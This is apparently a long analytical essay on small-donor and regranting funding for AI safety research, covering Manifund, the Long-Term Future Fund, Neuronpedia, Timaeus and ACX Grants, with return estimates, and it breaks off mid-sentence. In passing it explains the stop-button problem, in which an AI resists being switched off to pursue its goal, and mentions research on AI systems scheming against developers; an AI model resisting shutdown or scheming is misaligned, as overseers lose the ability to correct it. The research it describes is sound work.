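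Neuronpedia began as a game in which players guess what single neurons in a small language model respond to. Austin Chen paid its creator, former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, $2,500 from his regranting budget for work already done. Chen explained his decision on the Manifund page now titled *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. He was confident in judging web apps and thought this one represented $10,000 to $20,000 of engineering, but he had little idea whether it would help AI safety. Another donor asked why the network couldn't explain its own neurons, and Lin answered that the existing machine-written explanations weren't very good.

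By early 2024 Lin had dropped the game and was turning the site into a research tool with Bloom's help, starting with about 295,000 pages on features that Bloom had found. Chen later called the grant one of his most prescient. He was right about Lin, but Lin succeeded with a different product. Chen's advantage was his skill at judging software, and nothing in his explanation suggests that he knew Lin personally.

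The grant probably had little counterfactual impact, since soon after Chen's decision Lin won approval for $25,000 from "EV", presumably Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed EA Funds. Lin thanked Manifund warmly for being his first donor, so the encouragement may have helped. By February 2024 he had spent all his grants and was paying the costs himself while working more than 70 hours a week. The LTFF funded him next. Manifund also lists OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and SFF among Neuronpedia's later funders, and reports that DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's tools. *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, a later Manifund proposal, reports that more than $500,000 was raised through Neuronpedia and its parent organisation for projects linked to Bloom.

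### Why this work suits small funders

An independent researcher has no host organisation to pay a salary or vouch for the work, and their track record may be a single good blog post. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years, or roughly $100,000 a year, the rate the fund paid Bloom. Habryka started from 30 percent below industry pay, and thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40 percent on top for costs an employer usually covers, such as health insurance.

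The researcher also applies again soon, so a funder can start with a small grant and decide again with better evidence. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) and *December 2021* (2021) record John Wentworth's first two grants in the table, and Bergal and colleagues report his third and all of Alexander Turner's.

| Researcher | Successive grants |
|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | $50,000 (February 2023), $51,400 (mid-2023), six months from Lightspeed |
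| John Wentworth | $35,000 (May 2021), $50,000 (December 2021), $180,000 (September 2022) |
| Alexander Turner | $30,000 (2020), $30,000 (2021), $31,500 (2022), $220,000 (April 2023) |

A private funder paid Wentworth's $50,000 on the LTFF's recommendation, because the fund might not have been able to support such open-ended research. Habryka strongly disagreed with Turner's choice of research directions, but he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the LTFF's best of recent years, because the results had shown that Habryka was partly wrong. The table includes only researchers whom funders chose to pay again, so it leaves out people who got one grant and left the field.

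A first grant can be worth making even if the average applicant falls below the bar. Suppose one new researcher in ten is worth five times the bar and the rest are worth 0.4 times. The average is 0.86, so a $30,000 grant to a random one loses $4,200 compared with spending at the bar. If the grant reveals who the good ones are, and somebody then gives each of them $100,000, the gain is

0.1 × (5 − 1) × $100,000 = $40,000

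for each first grant. First grants therefore pay for themselves if they reveal a little over a tenth of the good researchers, or about one for every 95 grants, as long as funders would otherwise have missed those people. This argument favours donors who can spot good work quickly, and it fails if six months of research leave nobody any wiser.

### The LTFF's last years

For years the LTFF was the main fund for people like Bloom. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it made 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 37.4 percent of applications, or half if those it rejected at first sight are excluded. But applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, while money grew scarcer after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been large donors. At the end of 2022 the LTFF raised its bar to a level that would have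 excluded 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier that year. Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)* gives an acceptance rate of 19.3 percent for 2023 and a median grant of $25,000. The wiki is a weaker source than the fund's own report, but one would expect a fall of this kind.

Applicants typically waited about a month, but some waited much longer. In 2023 one applicant emailed the fund twice in four months without getting a reply, and a manager later apologised.

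The interruptions continued in 2025. Early that year the LTFF could not make grants that ran beyond 31 August, according to its application page, as quoted in a reader's comment on *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*. EA Funds then stopped all grantmaking from 1 June to 31 July, as its Animal Welfare Fund reported. A researcher whose money ran out in June had to wait at least two months for a new LTFF grant. Two months cost about $17,000 at the fund's usual rate, which many individual donors could cover.

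Yet the fund's managers didn't regard the typical independent project as an unusually good use of money. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund's lightly fictionalised list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a six-month stipend for independent research. A donor who funds a stranger's project of this sort is probably supporting work close to the fund's bar for grants. To do better than that, the donor has to know that a particular researcher is stronger than their application suggests, or cover a gap like the one in 2025.

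### The game that never appeared

In July 2022 the LTFF gave $100,000 to Conor Sullivan to develop and market a video game about the stop-button problem. The problem is that an AI system pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

Almost two years later, a reader going through the fund's grants searched online for the game and found only the fund's own entry. The studio, Lone Pine Games, had released one title, a city-building game from 2020 that it had since abandoned. The reader added that the YouTuber Rob Miles had already explained the stop-button problem to the public in two videos in 2017.

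The grant's main evaluator replied that the developer didn't seem to have done much with the money, and that this made the grant bad in retrospect. The evaluator probably wouldn't make it again, but noted that funding was very plentiful in mid-2022, that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of engineering at market rates, and that most software start-ups fail. This is a reasonable defence of taking risks in general, but a weaker one of this grant, because even a successful game might have achieved little. Universal Paperclips, a game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, had 450,000 players in 11 days. One commenter could not name anyone who had gone into AI safety because of it, although another knew several people who had first encountered the field's ideas through it.

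The reader also complained that some independent researchers had published no papers during their grants. Publication is a harsh test for a field that shares much of its work in blog posts, and Bloom would have failed it for most of his Manifund grant. One failed grant out of hundreds is also weak evidence about the average. But the fund's defenders had little evidence about the average either, because the only outside review of LTFF grants that commenters could point to covered about two dozen.

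### How much monitoring a small grant can afford

Bloom's first plan also failed, and his donors found out because he told them. The LTFF asks grantees for a progress report every six months, but it had paid for the game without tying any of the money to results. One manager said setting concrete conditions for payment could easily double the time it takes to evaluate an application. The fund can reclaim money that a grantee misuses, but the manager was reluctant to reclaim it for poor progress unless both sides had agreed in advance on what counted as poor progress. The manager also believed the developer had worked the promised hours.

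Staged payments would have made sense for the $100,000 game. By Habryka's 2019 figures, evaluating a stranger's application takes five to ten hours at about $85 an hour, so a second check of the same length would add $425 to $850. Suppose a donor pays half the grant at the start and half after this check, and one project in ten is visibly failing by then. Withholding the second half from failing projects saves 5 percent of the grant on average, which covers the check for grants above roughly $8,500 to $17,000. For the game, less than $1,000 of extra work would have protected $50,000. For a $5,000 gift, the check would cost more than it saves on average.

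Paying a grant in stages is much harder on people who live on it. When the LTFF ran short in 2023, a reader suggested giving researchers half their money at first, so the fund could support 14 people instead of ten. A manager answered that even a 12-month grant is rough to live on. With only three months guaranteed, many researchers would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies. Staged payments therefore suit a project with a product better than a person's living costs.

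Chen avoided the problem by paying for a website that already existed. A retroactive gift needs no monitoring, but only people who can afford to work unpaid first can receive one.

Another reader proposed spending 2 percent of all grant money on an outside evaluation. On a $25,000 grant, that is $500, or about six hours at $85 an hour. On a $2,500 grant, it buys a little over half an hour, enough to read a progress report and open the links. Lovis Heindrich, for example, asked for $8,000 for three months' pay and $3,000 mainly for computing power in his Manifund proposal, *Understanding SAE features using Sparse Feature Circuits*. In his final report, he explained how the project had changed and linked to a paper accepted for a workshop at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Anyone can confirm in minutes that the paper exists, but judging its quality takes expertise, which gives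 donors who work in the field an advantage.

### The case against funding people alone

Thomas Larsen, the LTFF manager who recommended Bloom's first grant, also encouraged him to apply for jobs at AI safety organisations because he thought people are generally more productive there. A researcher working alone can spend months on an idea that a good supervisor would have rejected within a week. One Manifund regrantor argued that even if far more money were available, it might be wrong to give talented young people stipends for one to three years, because many would still lack mentors, useful feedback and access to the most advanced models.

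Bloom partly disagreed. He accepted that mentorship was useful and planned to look for a mentor, but he already discussed his work regularly with other researchers. One, whom he described as well respected, had told him he might be learning more than he would at an organisation. Bloom also suggested that if the field was short of mentors, it might be better for some people to work without one. Neel Nanda disagreed with him. The outcome seems to support Nanda's view, since Bloom made his progress on sparse autoencoders after joining MATS under Nanda's supervision, though he also moved to a more promising subject at the same time.

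The strongest reply is that many independent researchers don't have a job offer to turn down. Larsen thought Bloom would probably not get a job because the posts were so competitive, and that it would then be great to pay him to work alone. Independent researchers can also pursue ideas that an employer would reject, as Turner's grants illustrate. Even so, if nobody will read the researcher's drafts, a donor may do more good by paying a few thousand dollars for travel to work alongside a mentor than by covering another month of living costs.

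### How far fellowships have taken over

By 2026 fellowships had taken over much of the early training of researchers, but people still needed to be paid afterwards. The LTFF helped bring about this change. In June 2022 it gave MATS $316,000 for an eight-week programme with seven mentors, and a year later MATS had 15 mentors. Many fellows then applied to the LTFF for money to continue their projects independently, so for a time the fellowship increased demand for independent grants. Fellows can also need smaller sums. One donor on Manifund gave $16,047 for computing power for four MATS scholars.

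LTFF managers' view of the alternatives to the fund changed within a couple of years. In *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, from a fundraising week in late 2024, they doubted that anyone would fully replace the fund soon, because proposed replacements tended to fail quickly or do less than planned. In 2026 Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other grantmakers had set up high-volume programmes for technical safety, career changes, policy and fieldbuilding. The first statement was meant to raise money and the second to explain a closure, but the second at least describes programmes that exist, such as Coefficient Giving's grants for career changes.

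Newer money tends to favour organisations. EA Funds runs its Transformative AI Fund on the assumption that a great deal of money is about to arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, had meant to spend his regranting budget on individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their developers. He instead gave $25,000, about half of what remained, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a conference venue and the forum LessWrong.

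Researchers without an organisation can still apply to Lightcone Commons or look for a Manifund regrantor. Regrantors typically give early-stage projects $5,000 to $50,000 (Manifund, 2025). FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to fund academics and independent researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, the programme is limited to people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because FAR.AI has too little capacity to evaluate anyone else. A donor with such a record may help a good researcher more by nominating them than by paying for a month of their time. Other donors can still cover a researcher's rent while they finish a project and wait for a funding decision.

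## First money for new organisations

In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues asked on Manifund for money to run a six-month research project, and four regrantors gave them about $143,000. The project became Timaeus, a research group that merged in June 2026 into a much larger one called Resolution. Weeks later, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. Manifund argues that this early funding alone repaid the whole cost of its regranting programme.

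### What the $143,000 started

Timaeus studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Sumio Watanabe founded. The team suspected that networks learn largely through phase transitions, abrupt changes a little like water freezing. Researchers who could detect these transitions might catch a dangerous ability or goal as it formed. In its Manifund proposal, the team promised to find out within six months whether this approach, developmental interpretability, was viable. When Timaeus announced its launch that October, it said the strongest criticism it knew was that nobody could yet tell how common these transitions were or whether they mattered for safety.

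Local knowledge clearly played a part. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Hubinger gave first, and Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money because of his endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting?* The fourth regrantor was Marcus Abramovitch, who also funded Bloom. Hoogland's Manifund account lists eight gifts, the first for $100,000 and the smallest for $45. The team had no other funding at the time but had already applied to SFF and Lightspeed.

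The results on the team's question were mixed. Timaeus reported in a later funding request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, that it had found sharp transitions in small models but only gentler stages in larger ones. It had also developed a way to measure how far a network's internal weights can change before its behaviour does. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI and an informal adviser to Timaeus, credited the group with popularising the study of how networks develop. But he doubted that the theory would explain much, because other elegant theories of neural networks had disappointed.

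SFF gave $455,000 in late 2023, and Coefficient Giving added $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. By then Timaeus was working with the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, which was looking for ways to supervise systems that may eventually outperform their supervisors. Resolution explains the merger partly by the fit between the two, since Timaeus's theory might show when to intervene in training and the institute's methods might show what to aim for. The founders also thought that one large organisation could raise money more easily and afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the process took six weeks from the first conversation, and $52 million of the money depends on hiring and computing needs.

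### How regranting works

The FTX Future Fund pioneered regranting in 2022, and Manifund adopted the model the next year. Regrantors have had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000, and each decides alone which grants to make. Manifund checks that each grant fits its charitable purpose, handles the paperwork and can pay within a week. It asks donors for an extra 5 percent towards its costs. Manifund (2025) prefers regrantors who already find promising leads through their day jobs and can spend at least five hours a month on grants.

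By mid-2026, Manifund's public dashboard showed that 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, totalling about $5.1 million, an average of roughly $15,000 a grant. Between April 2025 and June 2026, about half of the 146 grants were for $5,000 or less, but ten projects received 60 percent of the money.

Much of the money went to organisations that already had track records, so it was not first money. Three of the four biggest recipients in that period, Forethought, Lightcone Infrastructure and Apart Research, were in this group and together received $615,000, nearly a third of the total. Two of Lightcone's supporters wrote that it struggles to raise money from the usual funders. That is a fair reason to donate, but it has little to do with finding unknown projects.

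### The 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it had been a start-up and its donors had bought shares. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including SFF's grant. Manifund credits it with 20 percent of the money that Resolution raised in 2026, so the return is

(0.2 × $160,000,000) / $599,700 ≈ 53.

The regrantors' $143,000 would then have grown to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million budget of the whole programme to date.

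Manifund considers 20 percent conservative. Four of Resolution's seven founders came from Timaeus, but much of the credit may belong to Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist. The calculation also assumes that donors buy the same share of the organisation every year. In an ordinary start-up, each new round of investment shrinks earlier investors' shares, but Manifund makes no allowance for this.

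The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of the regrantors' stake |
|---|---|
| Manifund's figures | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus deserves 50% of the credit for Resolution | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus deserves 10% | $3.8 million |
| Only the unconditional $108 million counts | $5.15 million |
| New donors take a 20% share in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $3.9 million |

So the gift easily justifies the programme's cost if Timaeus deserves half the credit, but it does not under any of the last three assumptions, none of which is far-fetched.

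### Money raised and good done

The bigger problem is that later fundraising isn't impact. An investor can sell shares and keep the proceeds, but Resolution's $160 million is a cost, because Coefficient Giving could have spent it on something else that met its funding bar. If Resolution turns out to be no better than that alternative, creating it achieved nothing.

Suppose we accept that the regrantors are responsible for $7.6 million of Resolution's grant, and that Resolution does *k* times as much good per dollar as a grant at the bar. The gain is then

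$7.6 million × (*k* − 1),

which covers the programme's $5.2 million only if *k* is at least 1.7. Coefficient Giving's decision is some evidence that Resolution is above the bar. It is much weaker evidence that Resolution is that far above it, and an organisation founded in June has not had time to provide any better.

Other funders might also have funded Timaeus. SFF already had an application from the team and soon gave three times as much as the regrantors. Jesse Richardson, a Manifund employee, reviewed the grant with some enthusiasm in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025), but thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have received its later funding anyway. Richardson described the gain as a start several months sooner and more financial security. Hoogland agrees that the grant let Timaeus start months sooner, and is fairly sure that the regrantors' public endorsements also played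 a significant role in winning SFF's money.

If other funders deserve more than about 32 percent of the credit (1 − 5.2/7.6), the gift is no longer enough to justify the programme. But credit is hard to divide this way. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on AI safety, points out in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) that counterfactual contributions don't add up to the total, because a project may need its founders and its funder equally. It is simpler to ask how likely Timaeus was to start without the regrantors.

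Call that chance *p*. If Timaeus would have started anyway, the gift still bought some time, and three months is about a tenth of the period between its launch and the merger. If we value those months at a tenth of the whole, the stake is worth

$7.6 million × (1 − 0.9*p*).

The gift then repays the programme only if *p* is below about 35 percent. Richardson, Manifund's own reviewer, used the word "probable", which implies that *p* is above 50 percent and that the stake is worth less than $4.2 million. This gives us reason to doubt Manifund's headline claim.

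Manifund would value a few months' head start much more highly. It cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research, and infers that starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable. But a head start gained in 2023 would matter by then only if it lasted. Timaeus's later growth depended on grants and hiring, and either could have made up for a few months' delay.

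The gift may still have been a good one. It only had to do more good than $143,000 spent at the funding bar, not $5.2 million, and it may well have done many times more. But I doubt anyone could show this from fundraising totals.

### Hits, misses and luck

For its 2026 appeal, Manifund had Anthropic's Claude rank the regrants with hindsight and took most of its list of successes from the top of that ranking. The list also includes the grants to Long, Bloom and Neuronpedia.

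This is less damaging than it sounds, because the calculation compares one success with the cost of the whole programme and so already counts every other grant as worthless. A venture capital fund can reasonably judge itself in the same way. But the result can mislead a donor who uses it to predict the next programme. If each project has a 1 in 201 chance of a success on this scale, a second programme with as many projects has a 37 percent chance of producing none. A donor who makes five such gifts has about a 2.5 percent chance of funding one.

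An individual donor therefore can't rely on the average regrantor's odds. They need to know much more about the few projects they fund, or have a reason to give that would still apply if the project stayed small.

Manifund publishes grantees' reports, so disappointing results are public too, including one from Timaeus, the group that had just produced Manifund's best result. Timaeus asked again in 2024 for $670,000 for four projects, and received $80,680, including $50,000 from Gleave. Its final report arrived in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped. The team had never started one project and had not built the detector for hidden behaviours that another was meant to produce. It had left a third unpublished, partly because other researchers had taken up the key ideas, though some of the work fed into a later paper. The fourth led to a position paper and further research.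 The team could hardly have done everything it planned with about an eighth of the money it had asked for.

Gleave also gave $38,952 to Alex Lintz after the organisation Lintz had taken a career risk to start "didn't pan out". Lintz had started work with good reason to expect funding, which then fell through. Gleave thought such failures were normal for founders and wanted Lintz to be able to try again, but said he would not usually pay for this kind of work after the fact.

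### When larger funders came first

Apollo Research, by contrast, launched in May 2023 with eight people, and Tristan Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch gave it $335,000 between August and December. It later built early tests for scheming by AI systems, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, and now has about 40 staff. By ordinary standards, it has done at least as well as Timaeus.

But Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given Apollo $2 million, so the regrantors supplied only about 14 percent of this early money. A donor who follows large funders to an organisation they have already found is close to the baseline of giving to a foundation's grantee, perhaps a little above it if a young organisation can use the extra money quickly. Manifund admits that this success is less exciting than some of the others. It estimates a tenfold return, based on its guess that Apollo raised about $20 million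 from investors in 2026. The method it used for Timaeus gives a return of about 8.6 times.

The regrantors put more than twice as much into Apollo as into Timaeus, and an early instalment of $310,000 to Apollo was Manifund's largest grant at the time. Two years later, Manifund advised regrantors that the big foundations should already know of an organisation that has raised over $1 million, and Apollo would have been a weak candidate under that advice.

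### A person's first $100,000

Manifund claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. A professional's last $100,000 is by definition spent at the funding bar, so the claim is only that many people know of $100,000 worth of grants that are better than the bar.

The claim is plausible in this form, because nobody's network covers the whole field and, as Becker found, a person's first few grants use up the best opportunities they know about. Coefficient Giving's shortage of reviewers strengthens the case.

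Manifund's evidence, however, comes from an unusual group. Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic, Neel Nanda leads one at Google DeepMind, and Kidd runs MATS, where he sees scores of new researchers every year. Their results are weak evidence of how well a donor who works in a bank and reads about AI safety at weekends would do. Even a regrantor's grant that beats the bar adds little if a professional would soon have funded the same project.

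Manifund's plans also fit the claim only partly. If the first $100,000 is the best, a larger budget should go to more people. With $5 million, Manifund would give 20 people $50,000 each, but also 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each. The larger grants make sense if skill varies a lot and can be judged from past grants, but that is a different argument. A later proposal from Manifund (2026) is closer to the claim, with $50,000 each for more than 30 people if Manifund raises $2 million.

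Professional grantmakers have a good reply, which is that the last $100,000 is the wrong place to look for what they contribute. Stein-Perlman argues that most of a grantmaker's value comes from finding or creating projects far above the bar, and very little from sorting the ones near it. Someone who creates a $1 million opportunity worth ten times the bar, and gets it funded with money that would have gone to a grant at the bar, gains

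(10 − 1) × $1 million = $9 million.

Someone who gets $1 million to a project worth 1.5 times the bar gains $500,000, or one-eighteenth as much. On these numbers, a regrantor who spends $100,000 at 1.5 times the bar gains $50,000. A professional who creates one outstanding project in a career could gain more than a hundred such regrantors combined.

The figures are invented, and Stein-Perlman warns that many of his observations don't come from experience. His argument also supports amateur donors more than it first appears to, because he thinks that most great ideas come from a grantmaker's network and that superb opportunities go unfunded in areas nobody is watching. He would much rather have $300,000 of his own to give than rely on a sympathetic donor with the same sum, because some projects need a commitment before anyone has time to persuade a donor. Similarly, Manifund invites staff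 from Coefficient Giving and Longview to become regrantors because they come across grants too small or too odd for their employers.

Stein-Perlman and Manifund disagree most sharply about speed. Manifund tells donors to give early and fast, while Stein-Perlman writes that almost all of his well-informed friends regret their past donations, and that people who know little now and expect to learn more should generally wait. Hubinger could safely move fast because he had already worked with Hoogland. A donor who gives as fast without knowing the recipient as well takes the risk of an early gift but loses most of the benefit.

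### Who should start new projects

Cases like Timaeus might suggest that small funders should start projects and large ones should expand them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, fits that pattern well. Its founder, Jordan Schneider, was running it part-time on about $35,000 a year when Becker and Hubinger gave it roughly $38,000, its first outside grant. Becker thought other philanthropists were scared of the subject, partly for political reasons. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff, and Coefficient Giving is among its funders.

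Small funders can also break a deadlock. Manifund complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. When Timaeus was raising money, Weinberg considered offering a dominance assurance contract, which promises backers a bonus if a project misses its funding target. Hubinger's money had much the effect that such a contract is meant to have, since other funders followed.

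But large funders start organisations too. Apollo had $2 million from them in its first months. Coefficient Giving recruits founders itself. It has also given Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety, $50 million for two years, partly to incubate new organisations. Money may not be the main obstacle. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams is one of the bottlenecks, and worries that its own hiring will make this worse. A donor with $20,000 can't do much about that, except perhaps help a capable friend leave a job.

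Hubinger could act faster than the foundations because he already knew Hoogland. Size alone doesn't explain why the foundations left Timaeus to the regrantors. Even if a review costs a foundation $25,000 of staff time, a $143,000 project justifies that expense if its value per dollar is 1.2 times the foundation's bar. Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000, but SFF was willing to look at Timaeus and took longer.

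The first donor may also be backing something that better-informed funders have already turned down, the risk Todd warned about. Stein-Perlman, who calls this the winner's curse, suggests asking those funders what they know. Nanda considered the same problem before giving $60,000 to a fellowship for people who write about AI. He concluded that funders had missed it, so its lack of money was not a bad sign.

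After a small donor funds a project, a large donor still has to find it. In 2024 Gavin Leech of Arb Research asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update his survey of AI safety research. The regrantors Nanda and Kidd quickly gave $9,000, enough for a basic version. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy then read about the project in a post by Manifund, which led to the foundation's $5,000 grant. Manifund has since written that the foundation funded "the rest", but by Richardson's account other donors gave $12,000. A private gift of $9,000 would also have let Leech begin, but it would not have brought in Open Philanthropy without the public post.

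## Donors who ran their own small rounds

A donor who knows of no promising projects can put out an open call for them. This brings in ideas the donor wouldn't have heard from acquaintances, but most come from strangers, whom individual donors are poorly placed to judge. Two AI safety rounds, in 2022 and 2026, handled this problem differently.

### Three donors with $6,000

In November 2022, days after FTX collapsed, Leong, Morenikeji and Kristoffersson offered grants of up to $2,000 each, with $6,000 of their own money (*AI Safety Microgrant Round*, 2022). They called the round a proof of concept and wanted to reach people whose requests were so small that EA Funds might have too much overhead to handle them.

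The round was mainly for field-building, or bringing people into AI safety and helping them learn. The donors left out most technical projects because they expected them to be much harder to evaluate. The application form took less than 15 minutes to fill in, and applicants had 17 days to apply. Shortlisted applicants then had a call and sometimes received a few questions by email. They had to answer these within days so the donors could confirm a grant within a week.

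The donors also wanted a small sum to make a difference, so a grant had to cover at least a quarter of a project's funding or change the nature of the project. They would not pay to add an eleventh fellow to a programme of ten. One of them had recently paid $200 towards ten maths lessons, and the student used the results to win a further grant for lessons.

The three do not appear to have published how many people applied, whom they funded or what the grants achieved. When a reader asked about the round in June 2023, Leong replied that it had been a one-off and that he saw no need for another now that Lightcone and Nonlinear, another group that supports AI safety projects, had run their own. That reason is only partly convincing, because Lightcone's round drew about 600 requests averaging around $250,000, which made it a poor substitute for donors who would pay $200 for maths lessons.

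### Ten grants of $10,000

In 2026, Leo Gao, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), asked Austin Chen for help with the logistics of making small grants. Gao opened the programme the same day he sent Chen a document to review. By early July, Gao had made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical safety work, according to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*. Anyone could apply at any time with a project on alignment or anything else that interested Gao.

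He asked for unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, and had no patience for incremental papers or grant-application language. He also promised to rule thinkers "in not out", meaning he would judge people by their best ideas and forgive their worst. Writing as leogao in *leogao's Shortform*, he appears to have said of this programme that he did not expect to run short of money. He would judge each grant by whether someone should fund it, and look for more money if he found more good projects than he could afford.

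That lets Gao decide on each proposal as it arrives, as long as he is clear about how good a proposal must be for him to fund it. The three donors in the 2022 round had only $6,000, so they had to set a deadline, wait for it, and compare applicants with one another.

The proposals on Manifund's page for the programme include staff salaries at the campaign group PauseAI UK, a tool for checking that TypeScript software is correct, and a fellowship on the long-term future. An open call evidently attracts projects far from a donor's field even when the donor describes that field.

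It is too early to expect results from Gao's grants, and there may be none for a long time even if he chooses well. If one ambitious project in 20 is worth 30 times the funding bar and the rest are worth nothing, the average grant is worth 1.5 times the bar, so the grants are good ones. But ten such grants have a 60 percent chance of including no successes.

### What an open call gives up

Unlike Becker, who had private knowledge of Long, a donor who reads a stranger's application has to rely on knowing the subject. Both rounds were designed with this in mind. Gao mostly funded technical work, which he is qualified to judge, while Leong and his colleagues avoided it.

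Scott Alexander had no such limit in ACX Grants, which he runs through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to fund projects of many kinds. *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program* describes the first round, in which he had $1.5 million to give and received 656 applications. He soon realised that he could not judge most of them, so he recruited advisers. The ratings of his five biology advisers correlated with one another at 0.55, but his own uninformed guesses correlated with theirs at only 0.15.

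These two numbers allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy a donor loses by judging projects outside their field. If the advisers' mistakes were independent, one adviser's rating would have a correlation of √0.55, or about 0.74, with a project's true merit, and Alexander's guess would have a correlation of 0.15/0.74, or about 0.2. The gap would be narrower if the advisers shared some of their mistakes, but a donor in Alexander's position is still not far from choosing at random.

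Experience and better contacts did not solve the problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), Alexander writes that he passed over several AI alignment proposals because he could not fully evaluate them. Sometimes he could not find anyone to confirm that an applicant was legitimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he gave a similar reason for some of the 612 refusals.

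Alexander did have an audience. He thought his first round had prompted some people who would never have approached a foundation to start projects, or at least to mention them. Staff at large foundations told him they lacked good opportunities more than money. The LTFF offered to fund every good AI proposal he received, and another donor offered to consider the ones it didn't want. An open call can therefore help find projects for others to fund, but this works best for donors with many readers, which few have.

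### The donor's own minimum

Individual donors' review time has a cost even though it is unpaid. Five hours valued at $100 each come to $500, which is 5 percent of a $10,000 grant and 50 percent of a $1,000 grant. By the rule *C*/(*k* − 1), a project worth 1.2 times the bar must need at least $2,500 to justify those five hours. So individuals have a minimum grant size too, unless they already know whether the project is worth funding.

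An open call raises the minimum because the donor also has to read the applications they reject. ACX Grants funded 42 of its 654 applications in 2025, or about one in 16. At that rate, a donor who spends 15 minutes on every application and five more hours on each winner spends nine hours per grant. The table shows how valuable a project must be, as a multiple of the bar, to justify the donor's time.

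| Donor's position | Time per grant | Cost | $1,000 grant | $2,000 grant | $10,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows the person and the work | 30 minutes | $50 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.005 |
| Assesses one stranger | 5 hours | $500 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Runs an open call | 9 hours | $900 | 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.09 |

On these figures, Gao's $10,000 is a sensible size for an open call. Grants of $1,000 or $2,000 are much harder to justify, and they were worthwhile in the 2022 round only because it had a short form and a narrow scope. Even with those limits, a one-hour call with all three donors would have taken $300 worth of their time, or 15 percent of the largest grant they could make.

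Valuing a donor's time at $100 an hour is about right if the donor would otherwise have earned and donated that money, but too high if they would have watched television. A donor who enjoys reading applications might count the time as a benefit. Alexander warned such donors that they would not enjoy it. He wrote that he hoped to invent a new kind of institution to avoid running another round, though he has since run at least two more.

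Small rounds also take up applicants' time. kiankyars (2026) reports in *I did my first ever grant last month* that 85 people applied for about $5,700 in language model credits. If the form took 15 minutes, applicants spent about 21 hours on it in total. If it took two hours, they spent 170 hours, or more than four working weeks, and most of them got nothing. The donor also didn't check that the form recorded email addresses, and so couldn't contact the first 33 applicants. A foundation would probably not make that mistake, but it is easy to make in a first round.

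### Paying a person directly

The simplest way to pay a grantee is to send them money directly. In the United States, the donor can't deduct the payment, but the recipient owes no income tax on it if it is a genuine gift. The donor doesn't have to report gifts to that person up to an annual limit of $19,000 in 2026. Above the limit, the donor files a gift tax return but owes tax only after using up a lifetime exemption of $15 million.

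A research grant may not count as a gift for tax purposes. Money that someone receives in return for agreed work is generally taxable income, even if the arrangement is friendly. If a donor wants a contract with deadlines and a final report, the recipient will probably owe tax, and the donor may need to make the grant larger to cover it.

The United Kingdom has no separate gift tax, and a genuine gift is not income for the recipient there either. The gift may count towards inheritance tax if the donor dies within seven years, although some gifts are exempt, including £3,000 in total each tax year. The bigger cost is usually losing Gift Aid, which lets a charity reclaim basic-rate tax on donations. If a taxpayer donates £8,000, the charity ends up with £10,000, so a friend who receives £8,000 directly must do 1.25 times as much good with each pound as the charity would. For a donor who pays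 tax at 40 percent and claims the further relief, the figure is 1.67.

Sending the money can also be a nuisance. PayPal charged 2 to 3 percent when Alexander paid his first grantees. Banks limited the size of transfers, and his bank sometimes insisted that a recipient's account did not exist. These problems matter much more to a donor with dozens of grantees than to someone making one gift to a friend.

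### Paying through a charity

Many donors hold their charitable money in a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity owns and the donor recommends grants from. They got their tax deduction when they paid the money in, so they can't withdraw it to give to a friend. In the United States, the charity that holds the account owes a 20 percent tax on any grant from it to an individual, so these charities refuse to make such grants. Manifund notes in its offer to donors that most donor-advised funds support only established charities.

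A fiscal sponsor solves this by standing between the donor and the person. The process has four steps:

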